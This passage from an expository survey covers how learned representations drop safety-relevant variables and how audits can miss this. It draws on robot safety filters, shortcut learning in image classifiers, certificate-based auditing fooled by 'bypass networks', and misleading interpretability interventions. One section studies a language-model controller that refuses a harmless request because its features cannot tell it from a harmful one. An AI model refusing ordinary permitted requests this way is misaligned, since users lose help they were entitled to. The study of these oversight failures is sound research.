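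*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) shows that the original proof has a gap even under these assumptions. The proof separates two states by finding a starting point from which the agent can reach either in the same number of steps, so that the first action reveals which one it reached. Lamb and colleagues assumed that such a point always exists within $D$ steps. Levine and colleagues give a four-state system in which $D$ is 3 but the nearest such point for two of the states is 4 steps away. The learned model merges these two states, even though the agent can choose which of them it will be in four steps later.

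A longer horizon of $2D^2 + D$ steps, or 21 in this example, is enough whenever such a starting point exists. Some systems lack one because the agent always alternates between two groups of states, as in the example with the merged $s_0$ and $s_3$, so it can never reach members of different groups in the same number of steps. Levine and colleagues restore the guarantee by also training the encoder to predict its own next output.

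For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove a related result without the restriction to finitely many states. They train the encoder so that a second network can recover a whole sequence of actions from the first and last representations. If the recovery is exact and the actions in the data vary enough, the encoder cannot drop any direction that the actions can reach within the sequence, including unstable ones. Exact recovery is impossible when the sequence contains more numbers than the representation, so in practice the extra training term only makes the encoder more likely to keep those directions. With this term, the simple controller that had failed in all ten cart-and-pole trials succeeded in all ten. A simulated two-legged robot walked 9.15 metres on average, compared with less than a metre with the standard objective and 14.43 metres when it planned with the true simulator.

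Experiments have gone beyond the settings that the theorems cover. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains on single actions, with continuous states and effects that may be random, and lists these as differences from the setting of the multi-step proofs.

Another family of methods uses the reward to determine what an encoder should keep. Two states are *bisimilar* if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) trains encoders on a graded version of this idea, in which the distance between two representations should equal the difference in immediate reward plus a discounted difference in where the states lead. In the fruit game, this objective favors keeping the fruit, because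 its position affects a later reward. The theory bounds the error in estimated values from merging states a short distance apart.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a few consecutive camera frames reveal the full state, and the protection extends only to the reward the designer chose. If the reward in the opening boiler example depends only on the water level, and pressure never affects that level, then the states with safe and high pressure are bisimilar and the encoder should merge them. A penalty for bursting would separate them in theory. But an encoder learns from the rewards in its data, where this penalty would be very sparse because bursts almost never happen. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) traces weaknesses of this kind of training to sparse rewards.

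Later variants are meant to depend less on one reward. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the guarantee to every reward that depends only on the state. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) uses no reward and proves that its ideal encoder ignores anything that neither affects control nor is affected by it, which again includes the fruit.

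Forward prediction avoids these blind spots in theory, but it requires the encoder to retain everything that can be predicted. Rakelly and colleagues warn that an encoder with limited capacity might use it to represent a moving background and still lose the fruit.

### Wax that overheats out of sight

The fruit was in plain view, but Kim and colleagues studied the harder case in which the camera barely shows the dangerous variable. For the wax task from the opening section, they trained one world model on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings of a person lifting the pan off the hotplate by remote control.

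The researchers trained a safety filter on top of each model. The filter estimates how far from failure the robot would stay if it took a proposed action and then did its best to avoid failing. When that margin is too small, the filter substitutes its own action. The robot's default plan was to leave the pan where it was, so only the filter's actions could lift it.

The camera-only filter failed in 85 per cent of its trials, while the filter with infrared never failed. The camera-only filter often overrode the default plan well before the wax reached the 72 °C limit, but the action it substituted left the pan on the hotplate. Given a recording in which the arm lifts the pan in time, the camera-only model wrongly predicted that lifting would end in overheating. The filter could detect to some extent that it needed to intervene, but couldn't identify which action would help.

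The cause is clearer in a simulation where a vehicle heats up inside a hot disc and the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle has left. The camera-only filter learned to stop inside the disc, where the vehicle overheated without any visible sign, while the filter with infrared accelerated out. The camera-only filter had learned only to avoid images that showed failure, much as the predictor in the previous section could not tell success from a tampered camera.

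Kim and colleagues call this an *estimation gap*: the observations do not settle whether the system is unsafe right now.

### How 87 per cent accuracy hid the problem

An overseer might have looked for the gap in advance by training a linear probe to recognise overheating from the encoded images. Kim and colleagues trained such probes for both of their tasks, the second of which involves pouring rice. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases. *Normalised mutual information* is the share of the uncertainty about safety that the image removes.

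| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared camera | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |

For the wax, the probe's 87 per cent accuracy is weaker than it looks next to 97, because overheating was rare. In the researchers' tests of the model's predictions, only about one case in ten was unsafe, so a probe that always predicted "safe" would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. If the images used for the probe had the same mix, its accuracy and balanced accuracy together imply that it detected only about a third of the overheated cases.

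A probe can't raise its normalised mutual information by always guessing the common answer. A probe that ignored the image and always gave a 10 per cent chance of overheating would be 90 per cent accurate, but it would remove none of the uncertainty, so it would score zero. The camera's score of 0.221 is much closer to zero than to the infrared camera's 0.801.

Nobody can compute the mutual information between images and safety directly, so Kim and colleagues' score is a lower bound calculated from the probe's predicted probabilities. A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that it is present in a form that a linear probe can't read. In the wax task, the robot's behaviour supports the first explanation.

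### Rice in an opaque bottle

In the other task, a robot tips an opaque bottle over a plate and must not spill more than five grains of rice. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. The camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides information about that.

A separate program proposed short sequences of movements, and the world model estimated the chance that each would cause a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put that chance below 20 per cent for more than half of the sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once.

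This is a *prediction gap*, meaning that the failure is easy to recognise when it occurs but cannot be reliably forecast from the available observations. The probe does not detect this gap. In the rice task, the colour camera scored 0.962 on normalised mutual information because a spill is easy to see once it has happened. An overseer who checked only whether the representation reveals present danger would have approved the model.

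Kim and colleagues therefore also tested predictions 16 steps ahead on recordings held back from training. Overall accuracy was still almost identical, at about 98 per cent for both models. But when the two models disagreed, the model with touch was right about three times in four and the camera-only model about one time in four. An overseer would need to compare both models' predictions to find those cases.

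### Two remedies and their price

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a new model to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from colour images alone, so the robot needs only the colour camera at run time. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though that is too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 80 per cent.

The model became better at predicting how actions change the danger, so the filter learned that lifting the pan helps. But the encoder had not found a hidden temperature signal in the colour images. Its normalised mutual information was 0.15, no better than before. The filter still could not determine when to lift the pan. Assuming that infrared brightness rises linearly with temperature, it intervened too early, at about 67 °C on average, compared with 71 °C for the filter that could see infrared, and its timing varied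 almost three times as much.

For the rice, they changed the threshold at which a backup controller takes over, not the model. They recorded 50 spills and the probability of spilling that the model had given before each one. They set the threshold near the sixth-lowest of these values, so that at most about 12 per cent of such sequences would get through. This method is conformal calibration, described in the control-theory section. The camera-only model had given such low probabilities to spills that its threshold came out at 2 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the model with touch.

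| Share of 50 trials in which the robot poured | Camera only, calibrated | Camera and touch, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle (pouring spills rice) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle (pouring is harmless) | 18% | 60% |

Calibration made the two systems equally safe with a full bottle. However, the camera-only system also rejected most harmless movements, because its model barely distinguished between the two bottles.

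### How much caution a representation forces on a filter

The rice result suggests comparing encoders by the number of safe actions a filter must refuse at a fixed level of safety. Mootz and colleagues made this comparison with the simulated ball and block in their study of conservatism. They calibrated three filters to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. One used the representation of an ordinary world model, another used a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Overlap, as before, is the share of safe actions that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one.

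| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted when the block is the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder halved needless refusals. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of reachable goals, but 11 per cent of all runs ended against the block. The separate encoder's filter cut that to 1 per cent, although it let the ball touch a wall somewhat more often than the other filters.

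The column for the block matters most to an overseer. All three filters met the promised miss rate of about 2 per cent, so an audit of that rate would have passed them. But the rate is an average over all dangers, most of which were collisions that a filter could anticipate from the ball's position and speed. The ordinary world model's filter missed 15 per cent of cases of the danger that the encoder had dropped. In the 600 pairs of scenes described earlier, it refused the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it would have let the ball hit something in almost a fifth of the pairs.

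Mootz and colleagues trained this world model with the action-recovery term of Toso and colleagues, which provably protects reachable directions in linear systems. The ball's actions cannot move the block, so that protection doesn't extend to the block. More surprisingly, adding safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and the resulting filter distinguished the scenes in only 10 per cent of the pairs. The study covers one maze, with one training run per world model, so other ways of adding the labels may work better.

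Refusals depend on the form of the information a classifier receives, as well as on whether any is missing. The same small classifier refused 26 per cent of safe actions when it received the true state of the maze, including the block's position. It refused fewer with the separate encoder, whose output contains only information from the camera images and motion sensors. The true state contained enough information to identify the safe actions, but in a form that this classifier used poorly.

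### Separating missing information from poor use of it

In *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, Li and Shen (2026) offer a way to tell these causes apart when the representation has finitely many values. They compute the average loss of the best possible rule that uses the representation and subtract the loss of the best rule with full information. The difference is the *information gap*, which cannot be closed by training the rule. Any further loss comes from restricting the kind of rule or from fitting it badly.

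They applied this to language models. A controller decides whether the model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse, and it receives only the governing policy and two on/off features. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a small number of active features. In one pair of requests, chosen afterwards as an illustration, both features were off and the policy was the same. One request involved arranging an accessible meeting and a referral, and the other fabricated supporting documents. Human raters' scores gave these losses, where lower is better:

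| Request | Ask | Refuse | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible meeting | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

A controller that could distinguish the two requests would help with one and refuse the other, for an average loss of 0.05. If it can't distinguish them, its best option is to refuse both, which raises the average loss to 0.3125. Like the robot with the empty bottle, it refuses a harmless request because the representation merges it with a harmful one. Over 96 test cases, the information gap was 0.117 with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another trained independently, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap measures the information lost by keeping only two selected features, so it is little evidence of what the full set of activations contains.

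Li and Shen also show when testing scenes in pairs is enough. Suppose asking and helping are tied for best in one scene, asking and refusing in another, and refusing and helping in a third. Any two scenes share a best response, but no response is best in all three, so an auditor who compared them in pairs would find no conflict. They prove that with $m$ possible responses, an auditor may have to examine groups of up to $m$ scenes. Pairs were enough for the maze filter because it can only accept or refuse. A three-way conflict occurred in a controlled example, but one that the researchers found by searching natural requests did not recur when they repeated the test.

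### When nobody has named the missing variable

All of the robot and game experiments started from a variable the researchers already had in mind. Rakelly and colleagues trained a decoder to detect the fruit, Kim and colleagues labelled overheating from the infrared images, and Mootz and colleagues designed pairs of scenes around the block. These designs work well for showing that an encoder can lose a variable and how the loss affects a controller, but they don't estimate how often encoders in use have dropped a variable nobody thought to list.

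One response is to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained several networks to predict the next representation and made the filter steer away from actions on which they disagree. In simulations and on a robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, this prevented failures that the training data did not cover. The method works when a hazard leads to predictions the networks were not trained to make. It would not have found the missing block, because the two scenes in a typical pair had representations about 100,000 times closer together than those of different pairs. The networks would have received practically the same input for both scenes and disagreed to about the same extent on both.

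Adding an independent sensor is more promising, because an overseer can do it without knowing what the sensor will pick up. Based on the rice experiment, the overseer could train a second model with the extra sensor and inspect the cases where the two models disagree. This still requires a sensor that responds to the missing variable and an independent way to decide which model was right.

The labels are the weak point, because overlap and calibration both depend on a record of which actions turned out to be dangerous, and someone has to produce that record from some measurement. If Kim and colleagues had labelled their simulated vehicle's actions from the colour images, the vehicle that stopped inside the hot disc would have been recorded as completely safe.

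## Experiments with image classifiers that read the wrong feature

In the robot experiments, the overseer had to rely on a camera or an encoder that left something out. An overseer of an image classifier can usually see the whole image, but not which part of it the classifier's encoder responds to.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have separated the shapes, since the moons were smaller.

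A *shortcut*, in their definition, is a rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. Testing on more images from the same source cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule.

### Three coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues built a task for which they could work out exactly what such tests leave undetermined. Each image shows three handwritten digits side by side: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit is large if it is 5 or more and small otherwise. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the network must output whether the selected digit is large. If the pointer is a 7, the left digit a 2 and the right digit a 9, the pointer selects the 9 and the correct output is yes.

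The digits are also coloured. In the images the auditor sees, large digits are always red and small digits are always green, so a network could solve the task perfectly using only colour.

The main experiment used a range of shades between green and red, but a version with two pure colours is easier to follow. The audited networks have a separate small encoder for each digit, ending in a single unit that is supposed to turn on when the digit is large. The auditor has a log of images, unit values and answers. It shows what the unit does for small green digits and large red ones, but the other two combinations never occur. Four accounts of the unit fit this log:

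| What the unit responds to | Small green (in the log) | Small red (never occurs) | Large green (never occurs) | Large red (in the log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | off | off | on | on |
| colour | off | on | off | on |
| both together | off | off | off | on |
| either one | off | on | on | on |

With four possibilities for each of three digits, $4^3 = 64$ descriptions of the network fit the log.

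### Why the error has a floor

Suppose somebody edits one digit by changing its colour or by swapping it for a digit of the other size in the same colour. The image with 7, 2 and 9 allows six such edits. The shape rule and the colour rule give different answers for four of them: both edits to the pointer and both edits to the 9. Editing the 2 changes nothing under either rule, because the pointer does not select it. If the left and right digits are the same size, it makes no difference which one an edited pointer selects, so only two of the six edits distinguish the rules. The two kinds of image are about equally common, so the rules disagree on about half of all single edits.

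The opening section gave a general lower bound on the error of any learner that only observes, and the proof is short in this case. The log is the same whether the shape rule or the colour rule is true, so the learner makes the same predictions under both. Wherever the rules disagree about an edit, a prediction that is right under one is wrong under the other. The learner's two error rates therefore add up to at least 50 per cent, so at least one is 25 per cent or more. Choosing between the rules by coin toss gives an expected error of 25 per cent under either, and no method can guarantee less. If an edit may change two features at once, this minimum rises to 36 per cent.

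As with the boiler's logbook, more records of the same kind would not help, because they would leave the two middle columns of the table empty.

### What ordinary networks learned

The theorem does not determine which rule a network will learn. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on up to 60,000 images in which the shade always matched the size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26 per cent of the edits. The shape and colour rules give different answers on 27 per cent of edits in this version of the task, so the networks had learned the colour rule almost completely.

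The researchers repeated the training with a random shade for one digit in a hundred, and then for one in ten. The table gives the share of single-digit edits on which the network disagreed with the shape rule:

| Training images | Shade always matches size | 1 digit in 100 has a random shade | 1 digit in 10 has a random shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% |
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 22.6% |
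| 10,000 | 26.4% | 23.7% | 8.7% |
| 60,000 | 26.5% | 13.3% | 3.2% |

The theorem explains the left-hand column, but not the slow progress in the middle one. Ten thousand images contain about 300 digits with a random shade, so the data distinguish the rules. Yet the networks got 23.7 per cent of the edits wrong, compared with 0.1 per cent of new images from the same source. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a likely reason. Once a shortcut fits most of the training examples, those examples add little signal for learning the intended feature, and the network overfits to the few exceptions.

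Availability may explain why the networks learned colour first. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the term for how easily a network can extract a feature, as distinct from how reliably the feature predicts the label. They trained networks on artificial data with two features, one of which gave the right label 90 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. When they made the less reliable feature 64 times stronger in the input, the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, networks with a single hidden layer showed it, and deeper networks showed more. Colour is highly available in the digit task. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) found that in a similar set of coloured digits, colour accounts for more of the variation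 in the raw data than whether the digit is large or small.

### When retraining changes the flaw

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by training 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. They also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more on photographs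 from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures in which the training data favour the wrong rule, where one would expect every copy to have the same defect. The coloured digits are also underspecified, since shape and colour fit the training data equally well, but the outcome varied little. The 26.5 per cent in the table is an average over three training runs, so it is unlikely that any of them learned shape. Availability can thus turn an ambiguity in the data into the systematic kind of concealment defined in the opening section. An overseer might train several copies and look for unusual inputs on which they disagree. This simple check would work for the pixelated images, but it would fail for the coloured digits if every copy had learned colour, because the copies would agree.

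### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 image encoders record features that people generally can't see, and that an auditor inspecting the images would therefore be likely to miss. They trained linear probes to determine from an encoder's representation of an image how strongly the image had been compressed as a JPEG file. For some encoders trained on images and captions, the probes picked the correct setting out of six more than 80 per cent of the time. The representations also contained traces of the camera used to take the image.

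These traces probably come from the training data, where photographs of different subjects tend to differ in camera settings and processing. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, tested this by assigning a compression setting to each class of image and varying how many images in the class received it. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more the networks relied on compression. With strong links, accuracy rose on test images compressed in the same way and fell on the original test images. Networks that use the shortcut therefore score higher on test images from the same source as their training data. Likewise, in the experiment with coloured digits, networks that read colour scored 100 per cent on the auditor's images, compared with 98.7 per cent for networks trained with random shades half the time.

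An auditor will not think to vary compression without first considering that it might matter, but some remedies do not require the auditor to identify the shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly blurring images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale during training made networks much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. Reducing an existing encoder's sensitivity to compression also reduced its sensitivity to traces the researchers had not targeted.

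### Auditing where the candidates disagree

When the auditor can list the possible rules, Khanzadeh and colleagues offer a procedure that finds out which ones the network could be using. They call it Interventional Separation Selection. Each intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the observed image, and the auditor chooses a maximum cost, the *radius*. The procedure then runs as follows:

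1. Keep every candidate description of the network that fits the log.
2. Find the cheapest intervention within the radius for which two remaining candidates predict different outputs, and run it on the real network.
3. Discard every candidate that predicted the wrong output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no intervention within the radius separates any two remaining candidates.

In this example, the network reads colour throughout, and the image again has a red 7, a green 2 and a red 9. Changing one digit's size or colour counts as a distance of 1, and the radius is 2. The auditor starts with 64 candidates. Recolouring the 9 green changes the answer from yes to no, which rules out "shape" and "either feature" for the right-hand unit. Swapping the 9 for a small red digit leaves the answer at yes, which rules out "both together" and leaves only colour. Two similar edits to the pointer show what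 its unit responds to.

The left digit is harder to test because the pointer does not select it. The auditor recolours the pointer green, so that it selects the left digit, and changes that digit's colour or size in the same intervention. Two such interventions, each making two changes, are enough. Each of the six answers has halved the number of candidates, from 64 to 1. No method can guarantee to need fewer answers, because a yes-or-no answer cannot always eliminate more than half the candidates.

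The procedure can also stop with several candidates left. If the pointer's unit responds to either feature, it turns off only when the pointer is both small and green. Those two changes are all the radius allows, so the auditor can't also edit the left digit. Four candidates remain, one for each account of the left-hand unit, and all four make the same predictions for every intervention within the radius. An intervention with three changes could distinguish them.

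### What the certificate guarantees

If the original candidates include the true description of the network, every surviving candidate correctly predicts the network's output for every permitted intervention within the radius, including those nobody ran. In the version with shades, the output is a probability, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of that probability. This guarantee is not statistical, but it applies to only one starting image at a time. The auditor can check the stopping condition without knowing which description is true.

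With shades the list is infinite, so Khanzadeh and colleagues used integer programming, an exact optimisation method, to decide whether any two candidates still disagreed. Recolouring a digit cost the size of the change in shade, from 0 to 1, and swapping a digit cost 1. They compared the procedure with random probing, which runs permitted interventions at random until the same stopping condition holds. These are the averages for image edits on the 15 networks whose structure matched the candidates:

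| Radius | Permitted interventions | Interventions run by the procedure | Total cost | Total cost of random probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 212 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 33.9 |
| 1 | 757 | 37.6 | 22.4 | 333.1 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from skipping interventions on which the candidates already agree. At the smaller radius, picking at random among the remaining interventions cost 5.3, not much more than always picking the cheapest.

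The smaller certificate is cheap partly because it covers less. A radius of 0.5 excludes every swap and allows only moderate recolouring. For the networks that read colour, the shape rule mispredicted 6 per cent of interventions within this radius and 32 per cent within a radius of 1. An auditor who chooses a small radius to save money can therefore get a valid certificate for the region where the shortcut has the least effect.

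The researchers checked the certificates by running every permitted intervention on the networks. For 96 per cent of the images, the candidates included the true description, and every certificate was correct across 1,728 runs. The two-colour version had no failures in 53,496 such runs. A theorem guarantees these results, so they mainly confirm that the software works. When the true description was missing, as it was for the other 4 per cent of images, 12 per cent of the certificates were wrong.

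### A decision that goes around the unit

In every candidate, the pointer's unit determines which digit the network selects. Khanzadeh and colleagues also built *bypass networks*, in which a second encoder of the pointer determines the digit and the pointer's unit has no effect on the output. The unit and the second encoder always agree on the observed images, so the candidates fit the log perfectly.

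When the auditor could only edit images, every certificate for these networks was correct. The certificates covered only outputs, which the candidates could describe correctly whichever encoder produced them. In a second test, the auditor could also set the pointer's unit directly, which requires white-box access. At a radius of 1, 97 per cent of these runs ended with a void certificate, meaning that a surviving candidate was wrong about at least one permitted intervention. The extra access made the audit worse because the certificate now covered the unit as well.

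For the image with 7, 2 and 9 in the two-colour version, every candidate predicts that turning off the pointer's unit will make the network select the left digit. Because the candidates agree, the procedure never tests this prediction, but it relies on it to examine the left digit. It turns off the pointer's unit and recolours the 2 red. Turning off the unit has no effect, so the network still selects the 9 and outputs yes. The procedure infers that the left-hand unit turns on for a small red digit. It then turns off the pointer's unit and swaps the 2 for a large green digit, and gets another yes for the same reason. It concludes that the left-hand unit responds to either feature, when in fact it responds only to colour. One candidate remains, so the procedure stops and issues the certificate. One illustrated run ended with this mistake.

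The two-colour bypass networks select by colour, but an auditor who probed the pointer's unit would have concluded that they select by shape, because that unit gave the correct size for 99 per cent of digits whose colour did not match their size.

### What random checks can and cannot do

After issuing a certificate, an auditor can run randomly chosen permitted interventions and compare the results with the surviving candidates' predictions. A single contradiction refutes the list of candidates. Twenty such checks refuted 69 per cent of the void certificates at radius 1, and the other 31 per cent passed.

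As with the random tests discussed earlier, if the candidates are wrong on 5 per cent of the permitted interventions, twenty checks will catch this only 64 per cent of the time, and 60 checks are needed for a 95 per cent chance. Random checks also cover only the interventions that the auditor can perform. If nobody can set the pointer's unit, no number of image edits will reveal that it does nothing.

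Random probing did better on the bypass networks than the efficient procedure. At the radius of 1 it refuted the whole list of candidates in 97 per cent of runs, but used about three times as many interventions. It wastes most of them on questions to which every candidate gives the same answer, but the bypass could be detected with just such a question. Deliberately testing the assumption that the candidates share would have taken fewer interventions than either method, though the auditor would first have to realise that it was an assumption. On an image whose left and right digits differ in size, turning the pointer's unit on or off should change the answer, so one trial would have exposed the bypass.

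### Bypasses outside the laboratory

Some published models have a bypass by design. *Concept-based models* predict features that people can name, such as "black wings", and use them to reach a decision, such as the species of a bird. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that several of these models also have a side channel from the input to the final stage, because the list of named concepts is usually incomplete and the models would be less accurate without the side channel.

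The side channel matters for control because users are meant to be able to correct the concepts. A radiologist might tell the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, but if the decision depends mainly on the side channel, the correction may do very little, even if the model normally predicts bone spurs accurately. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a side channel can be benign, as long as training also rewards correct decisions when a person has set all the concepts by hand. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) sets concepts to right and wrong values and measures how much the decisions change, to test whether models use those concepts. A small change suggests that a model bypasses its concepts but does not prove it, since the models being compared may also differ in other ways, such as how much information their concept layers can hold.

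Khanzadeh and colleagues' certificates would be hard to extend to most classifiers. Finding the minimal intervention that separates two candidates is NP-complete in general, so the exact search can become infeasible as models grow. Their networks also had one known unit for each digit, whereas *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning in ordinary networks is spread over all the layers. Early layers mostly encode the shortcut, and later ones mostly lose the intended feature.

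An auditor can test a classifier by editing images, without needing a known unit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) presents a method that generates edited versions of natural and medical images, uses them to find features a classifier wrongly relies on, and makes the classifier less dependent on those features. An edit that changes the classifier's answer is direct evidence of what it responds to. But nobody can list all the rules a classifier of natural photographs might have learned, so an auditor who finds no further shortcuts this way cannot certify that there are none.

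## Experiments that intervene inside networks

Intervening inside a network can mislead an overseer about which causal pathways the network uses. An auditor who edits images has to guess which edit to try next, whereas an overseer with white-box access can change a variable that appears to carry a causal pathway and observe the effect on the output. In the bypass networks, however, setting a unit by hand led the auditor to a false conclusion. Work on language models has shown that some internal tests point to a pathway the network does not use, and that others make a pathway it does use look unimportant.

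### Swapping the carry in a sum

To add 27 and 64 on paper, you add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1, so the tens digit is 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 and the answer is 91. In 18 + 11 = 29, the carry is 0. Replacing the carry in the first sum with this 0 would change the answer to 81.

An *interchange intervention* tries the same swap inside a network. A researcher runs the network on 18 + 11 and stores the activations at a chosen place, then runs it on 27 + 64 and pastes in the stored activations at that place. If the output is 81, the activations there behave like the carry. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps for which the network gives the answer that the paper method predicts. At 100 per cent, the paper method is a causal abstraction of the network for the swaps tried.

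It is hard to know what to paste, because a network often spreads a variable over many neurons. An *alignment map* is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, one or more of which are supposed to hold the variable. Suppose a researcher thinks that the sum of two neurons holds the carry, and the neurons have the values 5 and 1 for one input and 2 and 0 for another. The map turns each pair into a sum and a difference, which gives (6, 4) and (2, 2). Replacing the first input's sum with the second's gives (2, 4), which maps back to neuron values of 3 and −1. Neither input produces that pair, so the rest of the network may receive activations that never arise in an ordinary run.

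Researchers usually find the map by training it. In a method called distributed alignment search, they freeze the network and adjust the map until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. This training rewards any map that gets the outputs right, whether or not the network ordinarily uses the variable that the map picks out.

### Maps that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted alignment map can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The most important assumption is that the activations in every layer still identify the input exactly, which lets a complicated enough map act as a lookup table. Such a map pairs the activations for 18 + 11 with "no carry", and after the swap it returns whatever activations make the rest of the network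 output 81. The proof also requires a countable set of inputs, layers from which every output is reachable, and enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that can't do the task. In one task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. Non-linear maps reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on this task even when the network's weights were random. In another, a language model is given text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to somebody, and it must output "Juana". Non-linear maps matched an algorithm for this task almost perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size tested. A model with random weights has no procedure for working out who received the mango, so the map must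 have supplied it.

As the largest of these models learned the task, the accuracy of the linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, whereas a non-linear map with eight layers was nearly perfect from start to finish. The linear map therefore better reflected what the model had learned. But an overseer who allowed only linear maps could miss variables that networks encode non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that such variables exist. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, which is the dilemma in their title.

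### A unit that is always zero

Linear maps have their own problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already pointed out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They illustrate it with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output. Units A and C both equal $x$, unit B is always 0, and the output is $2B + C$. In an ordinary run, only C affects the output, since B never changes and the output doesn't depend on A.

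A researcher can run the network on $x = 1$ and try to make it behave as if $x$ were 5. The researcher picks a direction in the space of activations, measures how far apart the runs on $x = 1$ and $x = 5$ are along it, and shifts the first run by that amount. Shifting C alone works, as expected, and so does shifting along a direction that gives equal weight to A and B. The runs differ by 4 in A and not at all in B, and the shift splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

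| Direction | A, B, C after the shift | Output | Output if the shift uses only the part that can affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 1, 0, 5 | 5 | 1.8 |
| A and B equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

Makelov and colleagues call the success of the A and B direction an *interpretability illusion*. Unit A varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and unit B could change the output but is normally inactive. The intervention joins them into a pathway that does not exist in ordinary runs. They report the same illusion in GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences like the one about the mango. A single direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. To detect such cases, they repeat the intervention with only the part of the direction that later weights do not cancel. If most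 of the effect disappears, they judge the original success an illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this check to unit C, which everyone agrees is genuine. As the last column shows, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so C keeps 20 per cent of its effect and fails. (By the same calculation, the A and B direction keeps 40 per cent, so in this example the check ranks the two the wrong way round.) They argue more broadly that the inputs determine how a layer's activations vary, and that there is no reason to expect this variation to avoid directions that later weights ignore. On this view, the so-called illusions are ordinary facts about distributed representations, which a good method should discover.

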